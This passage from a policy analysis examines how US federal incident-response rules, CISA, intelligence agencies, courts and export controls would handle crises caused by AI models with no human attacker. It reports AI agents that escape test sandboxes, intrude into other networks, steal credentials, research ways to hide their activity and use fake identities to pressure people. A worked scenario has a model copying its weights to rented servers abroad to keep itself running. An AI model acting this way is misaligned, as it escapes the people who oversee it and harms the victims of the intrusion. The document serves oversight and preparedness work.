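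Cho and colleagues, writing five days after the outage, mention only one contribution from CISA, a web page that referred users to CrowdStrike. CISA's *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes a larger effort through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with private companies. CISA held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, passed on guidance and analysed how attackers might exploit the outage. CISA says this sped up the repair of government systems, which is plausible, but it offers no supporting figures.

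The White House briefed President Biden, kept in regular contact with CrowdStrike and brought agencies together to assess the impact. An official quoted in The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* described the impact on each sector, including flights, emergency call centres, hospitals, transport and police. This is close to the assessment of cascading effects that PPD-41 requires of responders.

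None of these accounts mentions PPD-41 or a Cyber UCG. Agencies may have followed the directive without announcing it, but there is no public sign that they treated the outage as a significant cyber incident. Under the directive's text, they probably should have. The update reached computers through a network and made them unavailable, and the harm to the economy and public safety was obvious. If any of the affected airlines or banks were on Homeland Security's list of the most critical operators, the directive required a Cyber UCG.

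Officials may not have considered the outage a cyber incident because nobody had attacked. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) says the outages "were not caused by security incidents" but became national security events. If agencies again reason that a cyber incident requires an attack, they might leave PPD-41 unused after a model-caused incident too, even though its definition covers one.

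### How far does the CrowdStrike comparison go?

The CrowdStrike outage is a good precedent in several respects. The harm began at a technology company that had not intended it, and the victims could not fully explain or repair the damage without that company. CISA had no power over CrowdStrike but did not need it, because the company wanted the problem fixed as much as its customers did. CISA's most useful work was passing on reliable instructions and watching for people exploiting the outage, and it could do the same for the victims of an AI agent.

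CrowdStrike also investigated itself, as OpenAI later did. In December 2024, the Congressional Research Service still listed a CISA investigation as something Congress could order. If a Cyber UCG had formed, PPD-41 would have required a federal review of the response, though not necessarily of what went wrong inside the company.

The CrowdStrike outage is a weaker comparison when it comes to fixing the problem. CrowdStrike had to replace one bad file. Most customers could restart their computers and receive a safe version, while others had to delete the file by hand. The file did nothing new after the company identified it, whereas an AI agent may look for another way in after a victim closes the first one. No developer can send out a file that reliably removes a model's tendency to do this.

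Victims of an intrusion also have more to repair. The outage doesn't appear to have compromised customers' data, so computers were generally safe to use once they worked again. OpenAI's agents had taken credentials and data from Hugging Face, and restarting the machines would not have made those credentials safe again.

CrowdStrike's victims were also its customers, so it knew who they were and had a way to reach them. Hugging Face had not installed anything from OpenAI that caused the breach, and OpenAI did not know for several days that its agents were responsible. In 2024 CISA could direct victims to CrowdStrike in its first alert, but in July 2026 it would have had no vendor to name until OpenAI came forward.

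The CrowdStrike outage shows that asset response can work without an attacker when the source is known, cooperative and able to correct the fault. Any of these conditions may be missing in an incident caused by an AI model, and CISA can do little if the source is unable to correct the fault.

### Are ordinary security controls enough?

Many security professionals think the usual defences can manage rogue agents, which would make the limits of asset response less serious. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them and quoted others in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build in stronger safeguards. He accepted that this would somewhat reduce speed and capability, but called that a familiar trade-off in cybersecurity. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade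 of the security company SentinelOne took the hacks seriously but objected to people using them to support predictions of doom.

There is good evidence for their view. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help. In an alert of 30 November 2026, CISA reached a similar conclusion about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that attackers use to automate stages of an attack with language models. According to MeriTalk, CISA says these frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. An agent cannot exploit a patched flaw, whether or not somebody sent the agent.

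OpenAI's failures, such as resuming its tests after several warnings, were also fairly ordinary. A stricter company could have prevented the intrusion with existing methods.

Most of the alert's advice would suit a victim of a model acting by itself. CISA tells organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, divide their networks into segments, and store their logs where an intruder can't alter them. It also advises them to watch for sudden bursts of activity and decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reported the Irish national cyber agency's view that such tools tend to stumble into decoy systems because they currently favour speed over stealth. An agent trying to cheat on a test could well make the same mistake. Agents may get better at avoiding decoys, though. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched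 ways to disguise their activity.

Speed is a harder problem. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a live system offline can still take an hour. According to MeriTalk, research by Elastic, another security company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Both companies sell security products, but the FBI has also seen attackers using ARTEX gain privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. CISA could publish an alert in that time but could hardly get a team to the victim, so most of the defence would have to be in place beforehand.

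To reduce exposure, Roth wants organisations to justify every service, plug-in and stored credential that an intruder could reach, and to remove those they do not need. This works against human attackers, their tools and misbehaving models.

Good defences may not make the developer's role unimportant. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models have no chance of copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need supercomputers that essentially exist only in data centres. He was answering a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety concerns, that humans could not unplug such a model once it was deployed. The hardware requirement makes such an escape less likely, but "zero chance" goes too far. Companies rent out data-centre capacity, although a copy that needed so much of it would be easier to find. OpenAI's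 agents did not need to copy the model anywhere to attack Hugging Face. It was running on OpenAI's side, where no defender could reach it.

The 2026 incidents support the view that ordinary controls can stop rogue agents, but not the view that organisations will apply them well enough. OpenAI had a sandbox, monitoring tools and staff on call, and its agents still got out. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not notice. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most capable developers in the world, and many of their potential victims have much weaker defences than Hugging Face.

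Most of Hartman's measures also fall to the companies that run agents. CISA has advised these companies in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide it produced with international partners. The guide lists "behavioral misalignment" among the risks, according to TechNation, and CISA's own summary recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. The guide addresses developers as well as users, but CISA cannot make either follow it.

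### Does CISA have the capacity?

CISA would face a model-caused crisis with fewer people than it had during the CrowdStrike outage. It lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, as the Trump administration cut federal staff. The loss matters much more for sending specialists to victims and tracing other organisations at risk than for publishing alerts, which may be no slower.

The agency's leadership is largely temporary. An acting director introduced its new strategy in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* shows that the heads of its cybersecurity division and its threat-hunting work were also acting that autumn. Acting officials can make decisions, but they may find it harder to commit the agency to unfamiliar work, such as helping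 a developer contain its own model.

CISA is also busy with ordinary attackers, as its November alert shows. Its new strategy describes the threat as hostile states and "other malicious adversaries". Some of the strategy's commitments, such as detecting intruders quickly and keeping critical operations running, would also help against a rogue agent. CISA has given itself 180 days to explain how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results, so those details may not appear until late April 2027.

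Private companies could supply some of the missing staff, but they may be short of staff at the same time. The Legal 500 warns that surges in attacks, including AI-driven ones, can leave organisations unable to get immediate help from their preferred responders. In February 2025 CrowdStrike proposed that CISA keep private responders on retainer to expand national capacity (Friedman, 2025, *CrowdStrike proposes creating CISA-led program for national incident response*). CrowdStrike sells such services and stands to benefit. Still, the arrangement would suit a model-caused incident, since one developer's agents could breach many organisations in the same week.

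CISA has done some preparation specifically for AI. It ran two tabletop exercises in which companies, federal agencies and foreign partners talked through an imagined incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that the exercises were meant to look beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents. Participants examined how companies would handle a multistage AI incident and what information they would share with the government. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft of what became the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025.

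The playbook gives companies a way to share information about AI security incidents with CISA and each other. Responders lacked this in July 2026, when Hugging Face had the evidence of an intrusion and OpenAI had the explanation. The exercises' stated aims refer to incidents "involving an AI-enabled system", which is broad enough to include incidents caused by a model, but they do not mention a developer discovering that its own model is the intruder.

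Sharing under the playbook is voluntary, so its value depends on whether a developer thinks to contact CISA in the first hours. OpenAI's account of its first steps in July does not mention CISA.

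## What can intelligence support add when there is no adversary?

Intelligence support loses more of its usefulness than the other two lines when nobody meant to attack. US intelligence agencies mostly study foreign governments, groups and people, but the explanation for an incident like the one at Hugging Face is in an American company's records. The agencies could still help with the foreign side, for example by checking whether another government was involved. It is unclear who would organise that help, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) decided in 2025 to cut back the center that PPD-41 names for this line.

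### The four tasks

The White House gave the intelligence support line four tasks in 2016: building awareness of the threat and sharing related intelligence, analysing trends and events, identifying gaps in knowledge, and being able to "degrade or mitigate adversary threat capabilities". Only the last requires an adversary, but the other three are harder without one.

Awareness means knowing what an intruder is doing, how far it has got and what it will probably do next. Intelligence agencies might learn this about a foreign hacking group by intercepting its messages or watching its servers. OpenAI's agents left some traces on outside services, but the records that explained the intrusion were at OpenAI.

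Analysts would need similar records to identify trends. They could compare the incident reports that developers publish, but developers decide what to include. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, an analyst relying on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the test incidents in which the company lost control of agents.

Finding gaps in knowledge is the easiest of the four. On 17 July, it was possible to see without secret access that Hugging Face didn't know whose model had broken in or whether it was still running. Intelligence agencies normally use such gaps to decide what to collect. After an incident caused by a model, the gaps would mostly become questions for AI developers, which CISA or the FBI could ask as well as an intelligence agency could.

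The fourth task has no target when there is no adversary. An agency might weaken a hacking group by disrupting its servers abroad. Doing the same to OpenAI's agents would have meant sabotaging an American company's computers, when the company could switch the agents off itself. PPD-41 does not define "adversary", so one could argue that an agent that keeps looking for new ways into a network is one in practice. That reading would give the task a target, but it would not authorize any agency to attack the agent, because PPD-41 does not change agencies' legal powers.

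### Limits on collecting information about American companies

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for US intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or of international terrorists. It also protects "United States persons", a category that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and any other company incorporated in the country that is not directed and controlled by a foreign government.

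Agencies may collect information about US persons only in certain categories, under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Foreign intelligence is one of these categories, so an agency could look for signs that a foreign service had tampered with a developer's model. But agencies may not use foreign intelligence collection inside the United States to learn about US persons' domestic activities, and a faulty test on a developer's own computers is a domestic activity. Wiretapping inside the country for intelligence purposes generally also requires a court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a model acting by itself is neither.

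The rules allow more intelligence support in the first hours, when a foreign government is still a realistic suspect. In practice, they become more restrictive once a developer comes forward, which is also when responders learn where the best evidence is.

There are two ordinary ways around this problem. One is consent, which the executive order accepts as a basis for collection, so a developer could give its logs to the intelligence agencies. The other is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which offers companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats with the government. But Congress extended the Act only until 30 September 2026, according to Legis1, a website that covers legislation. Unless Congress has renewed it since, a developer's lawyers have more reason to advise against sharing.

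The other is law enforcement. The FBI is part of the intelligence community, but it can also obtain records through the courts and pass on what it learns. Intelligence support would then depend on threat response for its main evidence.

Secret collection would add little if the developer was cooperating, and it might discourage other developers from coming forward. This weakens the argument that a frontier model outside anyone's control is dangerous enough to justify looser rules. The argument is stronger when a developer conceals an incident, although investigators could seek a court order in that case too.

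### Proposed changes in Congress

Congress is considering a narrower role for the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on 21 May that it had approved an annual intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, said the bill would return the agencies to their core mission of collecting foreign intelligence, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*.

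The most important proposed change for this purpose is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which would limit the legal definition of national intelligence to information involving "foreign threats". The existing definition covers threats to the United States in general and any other matter bearing on national or homeland security, so a serious incident caused by an American model could plausibly qualify. Under the narrower definition, ODNI would find it harder to justify studying an American model's misbehaviour unless there was some foreign connection.

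The bill would also bar Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information that targets US persons, including American companies. The office's staff could still liaise and share information with companies. The Director of National Intelligence would have no police or subpoena powers, a restriction that has applied to the CIA since 1947.

The provisions on AI are also mainly about foreign threats. The NSA would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies that work for the military or the intelligence agencies. The programme would cover foreign efforts to misuse, copy or sabotage American AI systems. A developer that found its own model inside another company's network would have nothing to report under the programme unless it suspected foreign involvement. Another provision covers "unexpected behavior" by AI agents, but only where it could endanger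 the intelligence agencies' own information.

A proposed test facility at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center could be more useful. Outside researchers could examine commercial models there before release, with the developers' consent, and other federal agencies could use the facility if they covered the cost. If developers also allowed tests after an incident, analysts could study how a model behaves without all of its logs, though they would still need the logs to establish what it had done.

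### What intelligence agencies could still do

Intelligence agencies would be most useful for questions about other countries, where they have sources that the FBI, CISA and the developer lack. The four jobs below fit within PPD-41's broader tasks of awareness and analysis, though the directive does not list them separately.

Intelligence agencies could help rule out hidden foreign involvement, such as a foreign service planting instructions for an AI agent to read. While the FBI searched the developer's records, the agencies could check whether a foreign service had discussed the operation or prepared to receive the stolen data. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that no service was involved, since a careful one leaves few signs, but it would count for more if the developer's records also pointed to an accident.

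Such a conclusion could take time. After SolarWinds, the government needed nearly three weeks to name a probable culprit, and it may be harder to establish that there is none. The Senate bill would require analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and explain how confident they are, which is the right approach to an incident that could be an accident or a disguised attack. The victim and the developer might still learn little about the reasoning, because a Cyber UCG has to protect intelligence sources and methods.

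The agencies could also watch for governments taking advantage of the incident. A foreign service could hide its own intrusion among the agents' activity, expecting defenders to blame the model for everything. Or it could collect what the agents left behind, such as the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and use any that still worked.

The stakes would be much higher if a model copied its private weights to a server abroad. A government that seized the server could obtain a frontier model without breaking into the developer's network. Finding out whether this had happened would be ordinary foreign intelligence work, and the limits on studying American companies would be less of an obstacle. PPD-41's fourth task would apply again, because a hostile government holding the model would be an adversary whose capabilities the United States might want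 to degrade.

Intelligence agencies could also learn about similar incidents at foreign developers, which may not publish their failures and whose governments may prefer them not to. If agencies found that models in another country had escaped from tests in the same way, American developers could look for the same weakness. But the agencies would have to look for such failures specifically, because analysts asked only how capable a foreign model is might not report that it had attacked its own developer's servers.

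Finally, intelligence agencies could help foreign governments see that the event was an accident. If an American company's agent enters a foreign ministry's network, the ministry may suspect an American spy agency. The White House's annex makes international outreach part of a Cyber UCG's work, and intelligence agencies could support it through their contacts abroad. It should be fairly easy to convince a close ally such as Australia, whose Medicare portal one of OpenAI's agents entered. A rival government is less likely to be convinced, because American spies would deny involvement even if they were responsible. The developer's logs, or an investigation that the foreign government could check for itself, would be better evidence.

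Some in Congress are interested in this problem. The Senate bill would have the intelligence community's research agency study how the use of AI could lead to inadvertent escalation. That research would help prepare for a crisis, but the government would still need somebody to assemble and explain the evidence during one.

Not all of the agencies that would do much of the foreign work have been weakened. The CIA made its Center for Cyber Intelligence a full mission center in October 2025, giving it more resources to analyse and disrupt digital threats, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*. ODNI's director told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to combat foreign intelligence services planning cyberattacks, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization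 Effort*. Neither center has a stated role in explaining an American model's mistakes, but both could help if there were foreign involvement.

### Does the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center still exist?

Under PPD-41, ODNI leads intelligence support through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC). President Obama ordered the center's creation in February 2015 to combine what agencies knew about foreign cyber threats. As of 4 December 2026, there is no public confirmation of whether it still exists, even in reduced form.

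The uncertainty dates from August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, launched a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0 (ODNI, *ICYMI*, 2025). In a fact sheet on the plan, ODNI called CTIIC redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, already monitored cyber threats. It added that many other executive branch bodies coordinated cyber issues.

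ODNI said it would move the core functions and expertise of CTIIC and two other centers into the council and its own Mission Integration directorate. It called the change to CTIIC "descoping" and expected to save about $10 million a year. Defense One (2025), however, reported a decision to end CTIIC, which officials called critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, also wrote that the plan eliminated the center, and warned of a return to the poor coordination between agencies that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001.

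These accounts could all be accurate if the center has closed but some of its staff do similar work elsewhere. Later legislation does not settle whether it has closed. The section titles in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) mention ODNI's staffing and the biosecurity center from the same reorganisation, but not CTIIC. The Senate bill's section repealing various intelligence offices does not mention it either. Congress may simply have had nothing to repeal, because CTIIC was created on a president's instructions.

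ODNI would remain the lead agency under PPD-41 even if CTIIC had closed, much as Homeland Security kept asset response after the NCCIC became part of CISA. But victims, developers and other agencies may not know which office to contact. The National Intelligence Council can assess whether a foreign government was involved, but it is better known for considered, longer-term judgements than for exchanging information hour by hour.

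ODNI also has fewer people for this work. It had already shrunk by nearly 30 percent when the reorganisation began, and planned to shrink by nearly 50 percent in total. Congress authorised about $679 million for the director's management account in fiscal year 2026, and the Senate bill would authorise $568 million for 2027, excluding classified amounts. The director now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so ODNI would probably be involved in an AI crisis even if it had little intelligence to contribute.

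The cuts probably matter less for an incident caused purely by a model than for a foreign attack, because intelligence agencies have less to do. But several of their remaining jobs depend on combining information from the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and allied governments, which is the kind of work CTIIC was set up to do.

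## Which tasks belong to none of the three lines?

PPD-41 leaves at least six tasks unassigned after a model-caused incident. Someone must find out why the model acted as it did, decide whether to restrict, pause or withdraw it, and check independently that it has stopped everywhere. Someone must also search its past activity for other incidents, warn developers of similar models, and decide when it may run again. In 2026 the developers did most of this work themselves or invited a reviewer to do it. Federal agencies could force some of it, but Congress created their powers for other purposes and none clearly fits.

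### The six tasks

These tasks arise because a model is also a product or a research project. After an ordinary intrusion, responders remove the intruder and repair the victim's systems. After an AI crisis with no threat actor, the developer will usually want to run its model again, so someone has to decide when it may. Other developers may also be training models that behave in the same way.

PPD-41 nearly covers some of these tasks. The FBI's job of mitigating the immediate threat gives it a reason to ask whether every copy of the model has stopped running, and CISA's job of finding others at risk could extend to warning other developers. But the directive doesn't make either agency responsible for inspecting a developer's computers or deciding what happens to a model.

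The one federal order in the table did not follow an incident caused by a model. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline after the Commerce Department restricted them under export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government feared that people would misuse the models.

| Task | Nearest PPD-41 line | Who did it in 2026 | Who could compel it |
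|---|---|---|---|
| Find out why the model acted as it did | Threat response | OpenAI; METR and Redwood on a limited set of questions | A grand jury could demand records; no agency could clearly order experiments |
| Restrict, pause or withdraw the model | Threat response | OpenAI for its research models; Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under Commerce's order | Possibly Commerce, through export controls; a court, if someone has a legal claim |
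| Check independently that it has stopped and no copy runs elsewhere | Threat response | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | The FBI, with a warrant, if there is probable cause of a crime |
| Search past activity for undisclosed incidents | Threat and asset response | Anthropic and OpenAI; Transluce from outside | Investigators could demand records and search them; no agency could clearly order the developer to search |
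| Warn developers of similar models | Asset response and intelligence support | OpenAI and Anthropic, through public announcements | Nobody |
| Decide when the model may run again | None | OpenAI for its tests; Anthropic and Commerce for Fable 5 | Possibly Commerce, while an export restriction is in force |

To explain a model's behaviour, investigators may need not only documents but also to run the model again with different instructions or tools and see whether the behaviour returns. A grand jury can demand existing records, but it can't make a developer design an experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reported in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records.

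Anthropic's search of its past activity shows how much work this task can involve. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, and its three breaches involved only six of them. An outside inspector who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. An inspector would therefore need access to all the records and a good way of searching them. The review covered only evaluations, so it could not show what the models had done for customers.

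Of the six tasks, warning other developers is the closest to existing federal work. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with the one at the UK AI Security Institute, using public disclosures that varied widely in detail. In each case some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. CISA could send this sort of warning to every developer within days.

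### A worked case: a model copies itself to rented servers

Suppose an American developer is testing a frontier model that it also sells to customers. During a test, an agent copies the model's private weights, without being told to, to two groups of rented servers, one in the United States and one abroad. To rent the servers, it opens new accounts with the cloud companies and pays with a card that the developer gave it for routine expenses.

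| Time | Line at work | Decision needed | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | None | Whether to stop the test and call for help | The developer; no federal agency leads |
| Rest of the first day | All three, if the developer calls | Whether to form a Cyber UCG | The National Security Council's committees or the Cyber Response Group |
| | Threat response | Whether to cut off the servers at once or copy their contents first | The cloud companies; the FBI, with a warrant |
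| Second day | Threat and asset response | Whether to withdraw the model from customers | The developer, or possibly Commerce; nobody leads |
| Third to seventh day | Threat response and intelligence support | Whether to ask a foreign government to seize the servers abroad | The Cyber Response Group or a higher committee |
| | Threat response | When to conclude that no copy is running | Nobody leads |
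| Second week | Asset response | What to tell other developers | CISA could act; nobody leads |
| | None | Whether to run the model again | The developer; nobody leads |

In the first hour, the only warning may be an alert about a large outgoing transfer. No agency can act until somebody tells it, and PPD-41 does not require the developer to call. The developer can stop the test and trace the card payments to the cloud companies. Those companies can usually suspend an account under their own terms of service, which is faster than waiting for a court. But they would have to check that the request is genuine, because a saboteur might also ask them to shut down somebody's servers.

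An agent could plausibly open the accounts. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software registry. It failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and registered another way. In the UK tests, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. Agents with these abilities could rent more servers under names that nobody connects with the developer.

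Once the developer calls, the FBI has to consider that an insider or a foreign service may have stolen the weights. Its first difficult choice is whether to leave the servers running long enough to copy their contents. The contents could reveal other copies of the model, but each extra hour gives the model a chance to make more. PPD-41's rule about weighing investigators' needs against the victim's recovery does not address a delay that could let the model spread.

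Officials might also disagree about how serious the incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale of warning levels, and the institute rated the summer's incidents at level two. The signs of level four include evidence of strategic concealment and three or more indicators converging in one case. An agent that acquires servers without permission, hides the transfer and keeps itself running could show both on the first day. The incident might still rate as minor on PPD-41's scale, unless the model is good at hacking, and no rule links the two scales.

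By the second day, the developer's records show that no person ordered the copying. The same model is still serving customers, and one of their agents might do the same thing. CISA can advise on who would be harmed if the developer switched the model off. PPD-41 does not assign the shutdown decision to anyone, so it falls to the developer, which would lose revenue by switching the model off.

Asking a foreign government for help with servers on its territory reveals where to find the weights of an American frontier model. The FBI may want to seize the servers quickly, while intelligence agencies may prefer not to tell the foreign government about them. The Cyber Response Group can settle this disagreement.

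Nobody is responsible for declaring that the last copy is gone. The evidence would be spread among the cloud companies, the payment company and the developer, and none of them could see all of it. Even complete records from the known servers would not rule out another copy made from a server nobody had found.

The Cyber UCG may have dissolved by the second week, because one agency could manage the rest of the federal response once the known servers are offline. The developer might still be deciding whether to resume its test, and it would not have to wait for the review of the UCG's work.

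### What earlier studies found

Two studies published before the 2026 incidents identified several of these problems. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues described a plausible emergency for each threat, asked how the federal government could detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps. Their three main scenarios were a model that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor's theft of a model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

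Both studies found that the government depends heavily on developers to detect a problem. Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal reporting rules of the time covered the results of safety tests, but not a worrying capability that staff noticed in some other way. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025. Somani and colleagues added that independent evaluators do little to validate developers' monitoring, and that models may behave differently in tests. The Hugging Face case partly supports these findings. The victim detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help but could not tell whose model was responsible.

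Wasil and colleagues described how escalation can fail when a government staffer receives a credible warning and doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who doesn't understand why it matters. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Escalation can also fail inside a company. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert about suspicious activity and advised that the test could continue.

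The studies offered the least reassurance about containment. Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the dangerous model, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours, but they did not say which agency would order the halt. They also warned that nobody can "unrelease" weights that have spread. Somani and colleagues called firewalls and similar defences essential but possibly insufficient, especially if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Such defences can protect a victim without stopping the model, as they did at Hugging Face.

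The 2024 paper uses invented scenarios and does not test anyone's response, so it is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of how officials would perform. It also assumes far more powerful systems than those involved in the 2026 incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology did run tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, using an urgent loss-of-control scenario at an AI developer. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

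*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that most of the literature still focuses on preventing loss of control. Its framework for catastrophic incidents separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the worked case, responders would have to judge which applied before they knew how many copies existed.

### Could a court stop the model?

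The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms. An agency that wanted to stop a model against its developer's wishes would have to adapt an older power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a House bill that would let Homeland Security order a shutdown. California also lacks the power to order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

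A warrant is the most familiar option. Federal judges can authorise investigators to seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one, and can do so by telephone in an emergency. On the first day of the worked case, the FBI could reasonably suspect a theft of trade secrets, so it could probably get a warrant for the servers in the United States. The grounds for a warrant weaken once the developer shows that nobody intended the copying.

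Since 2016 federal rules have also let a judge authorise remote searches when somebody has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking their owners. This is an encouraging precedent for removing copies of a model from many machines at once. But those servers had been hacked, whereas a model that rents its servers has damaged nothing on them, so investigators would have to rely on the hidden-location rule. They would also still need a suspected crime.

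A court could also issue an injunction ordering a developer or cloud company to stop running the model. The government or a victim would need a legal claim against the company and would usually have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A victim whose network is still under attack has a good chance of showing this, but it is harder to show when the injunction targets a copy of the model that has not attacked anyone.

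Courts can sometimes use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to make other companies help carry out their orders. In 2016 the Justice Department used it to obtain an order for Apple to help unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A cloud company would probably object less to isolating a few servers, but the act only helps courts carry out orders they already have authority to make. None of these orders would let the FBI seize a server in another country without that country's help.

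### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry to promote the "national defense". Congress has widened that term, and federal guidance says some of the act's powers can be used to respond to cyberattacks. The act was due to expire in September 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still treated it as available when he threatened to use it against Anthropic, as Rozenshtein (2026) described in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Before using the act, a responder would have to confirm that the relevant powers were in force.

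Its best-known power lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other work. Another lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory use these powers to push companies away from dangerous models by making them prioritize other projects, or to secure cloud capacity in a crisis. In the worked case, an official might claim the rented servers for government use to displace the model. The official would have to know which servers to claim, and a cooperative cloud company could switch them off instead.

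The main doubt is that the government has used the act to increase production, not to stop it. Hegseth's threat was also meant to make Anthropic supply its technology. The Institute for Law & AI says no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and Lawfare describes the broader powers as largely untested. Relying on these powers in an emergency would be risky because a court might not accept their use.

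The act may be more useful for getting information. Section 705 lets the government collect it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Biden administration used this section to make developers report safety test results. The same power might support a demand for records of past incidents. Critics said the administration had stretched the law. The Institute for Law & AI found their arguments weak but agreed that continuous reporting was unusual. Section 708 could help with warnings, because it protects companies from antitrust claims over actions they take under voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous behaviour.

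### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Export controls are the only power the government is known to have used to take a frontier model offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards prompted the letter. A former White House official called the danger grave, while Anthropic said that the flaws the method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

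Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt the order's legal basis. First, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but it applied to all foreign nationals and identified no such use. Second, the Commerce Department has to treat access to a model as an export. Its rules say that releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export, but someone who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce could reply that users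 can train a rival model on those answers. However, the rules have generally excluded cloud services, and they do not treat potential access to technology as a release.

These rules would fit one part of the worked case better. Weights moved to a foreign server have gone abroad in the ordinary sense, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest candidate for these rules. But a licence requirement can't bring them back, and it is hard to say the developer exported something its model took without permission. The order would not cover the American server either, unless a foreign national had access to it.

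An order like the one in June also might not stop an internal test. The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were running inside OpenAI, where American staff could have kept working with them. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Companies still cannot dismiss the threat of export controls. A senior member of the White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that it would probably use them again against a company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

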